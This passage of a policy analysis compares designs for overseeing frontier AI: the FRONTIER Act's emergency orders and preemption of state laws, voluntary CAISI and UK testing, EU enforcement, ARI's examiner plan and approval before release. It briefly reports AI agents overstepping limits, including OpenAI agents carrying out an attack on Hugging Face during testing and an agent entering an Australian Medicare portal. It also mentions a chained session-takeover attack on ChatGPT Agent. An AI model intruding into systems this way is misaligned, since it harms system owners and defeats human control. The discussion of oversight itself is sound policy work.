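The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. In an emergency, a provisional order could take effect without warning and last up to 45 days. The company could demand a hearing at the Commerce Department, where the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence for the order. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after a new finding. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and someone who wilfully disobeyed could go to prison for up to ten years.

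Under the bill, a company could challenge a provisional order in court only on constitutional grounds until a final order was issued. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse, a judge might never review the evidence. Major models appear every few months, so a developer would lose a large part of its lead during a 45-day suspension. ARI would give officials only 72 hours before they had to ask a court for an extension, although the order would stay in force for a limited time while the court decided. That seems a better balance, since three days are enough to stop a dangerous release and write down the reasons.

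The bill sets the same threshold for a catastrophe as the state laws, so the attack on Hugging Face would probably not have justified an order. The attack would be easier to report under the bill than under the state laws, though, because the bill counts any loss of control as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is hurt.

A rival bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of powerful systems, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The bill covers only systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It therefore appears to exclude the Hugging Face attack, since OpenAI's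 agents were in a test and the model was unreleased.

Government may already be stopping models without any of these procedures. ARI claims that the Trump administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". If so, companies have no published standard to meet, and the public can't examine the government's reasons. The FRONTIER Act would end this practice for imminent catastrophic risks by making its emergency orders the only way anyone in the federal government, including the president, could restrict a model on that ground.

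### Which state laws would survive

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. These are the core of the California, New York and Illinois laws. Supporters argue that one national standard is cheaper to follow than fifty, and that a model released in one state reaches all the others.

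The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimates that displacing state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. But Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that about $561 billion of this is tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and that the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate also covers all state AI laws. Replacing only the three frontier laws would save much less, because they are so similar.

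"New" duties could mean those that states create after Congress acts, or any that go beyond general law. The second reading would displace SB 53. The bill's text supports that reading because it bars states from enforcing such laws as well as adopting them.

There could be a period with no rules, because the ban on state laws has no delayed start, while developers would have a year to publish a federal framework and arrange the first compliance audit. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, Khan (2026) warned of the same problem in OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a federal law. The tests and institutions meant to replace state laws will take years to build, but Congress can displace those laws with a single sentence of legislation.

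Some state protections are also stronger. California bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever a developer makes them, while the FRONTIER Act would penalise false statements only in particular documents, such as model reports and filings with the government. The FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower rules. California's would probably remain in force, since protection for employees isn't among the three displaced areas, but an engineer in a state without such a law would gain no protection. Obernolte has proposed whistleblower protection in a separate bill.

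The White House has also tried to weaken state laws without Congress. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes a privacy group as saying that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. Even if the group is right, political pressure can work. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), a Republican's frontier AI bill in Utah passed a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House wrote to oppose it.

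Congress has moved towards letting states keep their own AI laws. The FRONTIER Act came out of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). That draft would have displaced state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and 203 state lawmakers signed a letter against it. On 19 November Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, released an outline of a new version in which states could keep laws that protect people more than the federal one does. Somebody would have to decide which laws those are, and that would be hard if, for example, a state law set a shorter reporting deadline but defined an incident more narrowly.

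Trahan has not released the new text. Members of both parties sponsor the bill, which has five original cosponsors (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Trahan's office has quoted nine organisations in support. But Saxena reported in September that none of the eleven AI bills to clear committee had reached the House floor (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The sponsors will have to start again when this Congress ends in early January.

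Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues say in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that it is unclear what form AI legislation will take. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects the new majorities to push for frontier safety rules but says the timing is uncertain because Republicans still hold the White House.

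### Testing alongside the companies

Governments can test models without a new law. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, already do so under voluntary agreements with developers. They often receive models before release, and sometimes get information or access that ordinary customers can't. In 2025, for example, OpenAI gave British testers details of its unpublished safeguards against biological misuse and access to versions of its models with some protections removed.

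These tests find real faults. The same year, CAISI discovered that an attacker could combine several weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user, and take over the user's session. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses within one business day of the report. A public audit months later would have helped the people at risk much less.

Government can also bring knowledge that companies lack. An intelligence agency may know which step has stopped real groups from making a weapon, and a tester who knew this could ask much better questions than a tester working from textbooks. Khan cautions that the security clearances and data-sharing arrangements for this work don't yet exist in usable form.

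A voluntary test shows what one team found in one version of a model, with the time and access it had. It does not certify that the model is safe. The British institute is not a regulator and doesn't declare models safe. When a company writes that an official body tested its model, readers still need to know how long the test lasted, what it found and whether the company fixed any problems. The developer could also change a classifier the following week, or stop offering early access.

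OpenAI wants Congress to make CAISI's tests compulsory for the most capable models. CAISI would evaluate a model and its safeguards and recommend changes, and the developer would publish the findings with its response. But the developer would still decide whether to release the model. Khan compares this to a well-funded government red team with a disclosure rule. She thinks the plan could work for most risks but not for the worst ones, because neither disclosure nor a later lawsuit can undo an epidemic.

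### Powers in Europe, and a plan in Australia

The European Union also leaves the decision to the developer, but its officials have more power to intervene. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce its rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, appoint independent experts and test a model itself, including by accessing the model's source code. It can require a company to add safeguards, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine the company if it refuses.

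The Commission's enforcement powers let officials act on a bad assessment without approving the good ones, so a company can't claim the Commission's endorsement. The main weakness is that the Commission usually acts after a release, when a model may already be widely used. A recall also does little once people have downloaded the weights. By the end of November the Commission had held these powers for only four months, so there was little record to judge them by.

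Many countries have no frontier developer of their own to examine. In November 2026 Australia's government planned a new regulator after an OpenAI agent entered a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. American state laws would help little in such a case, because they require reports to American officials and mostly cover incidents that cause deaths, injuries or enormous damage. Australia could require companies that sell there to report intrusions directly to its government, and bar those that don't. But it would still depend on the developer, or on foreign testers, for most of what it knew about the model.

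### Government examiners

ARI wants federal officials to examine developers from the start. Its plan covers companies that have trained a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The government would set minimum standards for how their safety frameworks address weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, harmful manipulation and loss of control. One team would test the models, and another would continuously examine each company's practices, much as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks.

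The two teams would catch different failures. A test can show that a model has crossed a danger threshold without the company responding, and inspecting records can show that the company never ran a test it had promised. The inspectors would check compliance with the framework and judge whether the framework was good enough. ARI would let private verifiers take over part of the compliance work in stages, if enough qualified ones appear, but officials would always decide whether the framework is adequate. Developers' fees would pass through a fund that the regulator manages, which should weaken the verifiers' incentive to please developers.

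Khan argues that government could assess frontier AI developers itself because there are only about five of them. The United States relies on private assessors to check cloud-computing services for federal agencies because there are too many services for officials to check. For frontier AI, she argues, government-run assessment could be faster to set up and more independent than a new private industry. She presents it as an option for Congress to consider, and accepts that a mix of government and private assessors might make sense as the number of models grows.

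The cost would be manageable. Suppose the government assigned 30 examiners to each of the five developers. At $400,000 a year each, including equipment and overheads, the examiners would cost $60 million a year, or $12 million per developer. That is 0.06% of revenue for a developer that takes in $20 billion. But 150 examiners would be a large share of the few hundred people worldwide who do this work full-time, and the companies can pay them more than the government can.

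Official examiners can also become too close to the companies they supervise, as the Federal Reserve's did before 2008. ARI would rotate the teams and restrict moves between government and industry. Those restrictions would make examiners more independent but harder to recruit, since most people with the right skills have worked for a frontier developer or might want to.

Another difficulty is ARI's rule that safety standards may never fall. Several developers have already weakened their promises on their own, and the rule would stop companies from lobbying to do the same. ARI would let regulators relax a technical requirement if safety research made it unnecessary, as long as the public's margin of safety stayed the same. Nobody can yet measure that margin well, so regulators might keep useless tests for fear of appearing to lower the standard.

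### Approval before release

The strongest design would let government block or reverse the deployment of any model that fails its tests. According to Khan, Anthropic proposed this in June 2026, eight days after OpenAI published its own plan. Anthropic based its proposal on aviation.

Requiring approval before release puts the burden of proof on the developer. Under every weaker design, a company that disagrees with an official tester can release the model anyway and argue later. When the harm would be irreversible, it makes sense to settle the disagreement before release.

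The case against requiring government approval begins with delay, a long-standing complaint about the FDA. An agency has a reason to be too cautious because the public will more readily blame it for allowing a disaster than for delaying a discovery. Approval also gives whoever controls the agency power over the companies. A president could use that power to punish a critic or favour an ally, and a company that was refused approval would find it hard to prove that safety wasn't the real reason. Published criteria and quick access to a court would reduce this danger.

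Approval on release day would also come too late to prevent accidents during testing, such as the attack on Hugging Face, so ARI and the FRONTIER Act both cover internal use. Requiring approval for each internal use would be far more intrusive, because developers modify their models constantly. It would probably be more practical to approve the conditions for dangerous tests, such as isolation from the internet, and then inspect the company to check that it keeps to them.

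### A regulator without staff

Every design can fail if officials have more work than they can do, so the rules need a default for evaluations that aren't finished on time. Under OpenAI's proposal, if CAISI didn't finish on time, the developer could release the model without penalty. Suppose five developers each submit eight models a year and CAISI has enough people to evaluate 30. Developers would then release ten of the 40 models without a completed evaluation. A company that wanted to hide a problem with its model could submit it when the queue was longest.

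Khan estimates that the June draft of the Great American AI Act implied funding of about $100 million a year for CAISI. She argues that the tests are fairly cheap to run, so the shortage would be of experts, whom companies also want to hire. She suggests matching the budget to the number of evaluations, or giving CAISI a limited extension when it runs late. An extension would make developers wait longer because the government is understaffed, but it would at least give them a reason to lobby for a better-funded agency.

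Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the duty to have an adequacy assessment would begin a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first verifier with room for a client. If no licence were ever issued, the duty would never begin. Even if officials met the 180-day deadline for writing the licensing rules, the first assessments might not be due until more than 18 months after the bill became law.

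That schedule looks optimistic. The Under Secretary would have to write standards for frameworks, criteria for changes to models and rules for verifiers, all within 180 days. A single definition can take much longer. In her comments on OpenAI's proposal, Khan points to a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed it, officials still had not settled which incidents companies must report.

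An overworked agency can also do harm by approving everything. It might check only that each report has the required sections, while the public assumes that somebody has examined the model. The agency could prevent this misunderstanding by publishing which models it tested, which reports it only received, and how many staff days it spent on each.

### When both the company and government have approved

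After a disaster, a developer could say that officials had approved its model, and the officials could say that they had relied on the developer's data. Something similar happened after the 737 MAX crashes.

Knowing that somebody else will check can also make a developer less careful. Suppose a developer misses 10% of dangerous models, and an official test misses 20% of those that reach it. If their mistakes are independent, only 2% of dangerous models get past both. But if the developer relies on the official test and starts missing 50%, then 10% get past both, and the public has paid for a regulator without becoming any safer. If the officials mostly reuse the developer's own tests, the two will also tend to miss the same models.

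The best protection is to make the developer pay for harm even when its model has passed. American law doesn't always do this, as two Supreme Court cases show. In 2008 the court barred a lawsuit by a man whose heart catheter had burst, because the FDA had approved the device and a clause in the law on medical devices overrode stricter state requirements. A year later the court upheld an award to a musician who had lost her arm after a drug injection, although the FDA had approved the drug's warning label. The law on drugs had no similar clause, so whether official approval protects a company can depend on a few words in a statute.

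ARI deals with this directly by giving developers no legal protection for passing an examination. The FRONTIER Act doesn't give developers immunity either, but it bans new state obligations, and a company might argue, as the catheter's maker did, that an ordinary lawsuit imposes one. That argument would probably fail because the bill leaves generally applicable state laws in force. Congress could remove the doubt by mentioning lawsuits explicitly.

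| Design | Who decides on release | What officials have vouched for | Who answers if the model causes harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports (California) | Developer | Nothing | Developer |
| Licensed verifiers (FRONTIER Act) | Developer, unless officials issue an emergency order | The verifier's competence and independence | Developer; the verifier may lose its licence |
| Official tests (OpenAI's proposal) | Developer | The results of their own tests | Developer, which must also have published its response to the tests |
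| Intervention after release (EU) | Developer, though officials can order a recall | Nothing | Developer |
| Direct examination (ARI) | Developer, if it meets federal standards | The framework's adequacy | Developer, with no protection for passing |
| Approval before release (Anthropic's proposal) | Developer and government | The model's fitness for release | Developer, unless the law treats approval as a defence |

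The table's last column never lists officials because victims can seldom sue them. American law generally protects federal agencies from claims over decisions that involve judgement and policy, and deciding whether a model is safe enough would almost certainly qualify. If an agency's approval also protected the company, people harmed by the model might have nobody to sue.

Officials can still answer to Congress, auditors and the public, but only if they leave a record. An agency that approves a model could publish what it tested, what it accepted on the company's word and what it did not examine. After a failure, investigators could tell whether the developer had misled the officials or the officials had missed something in the evidence they had.
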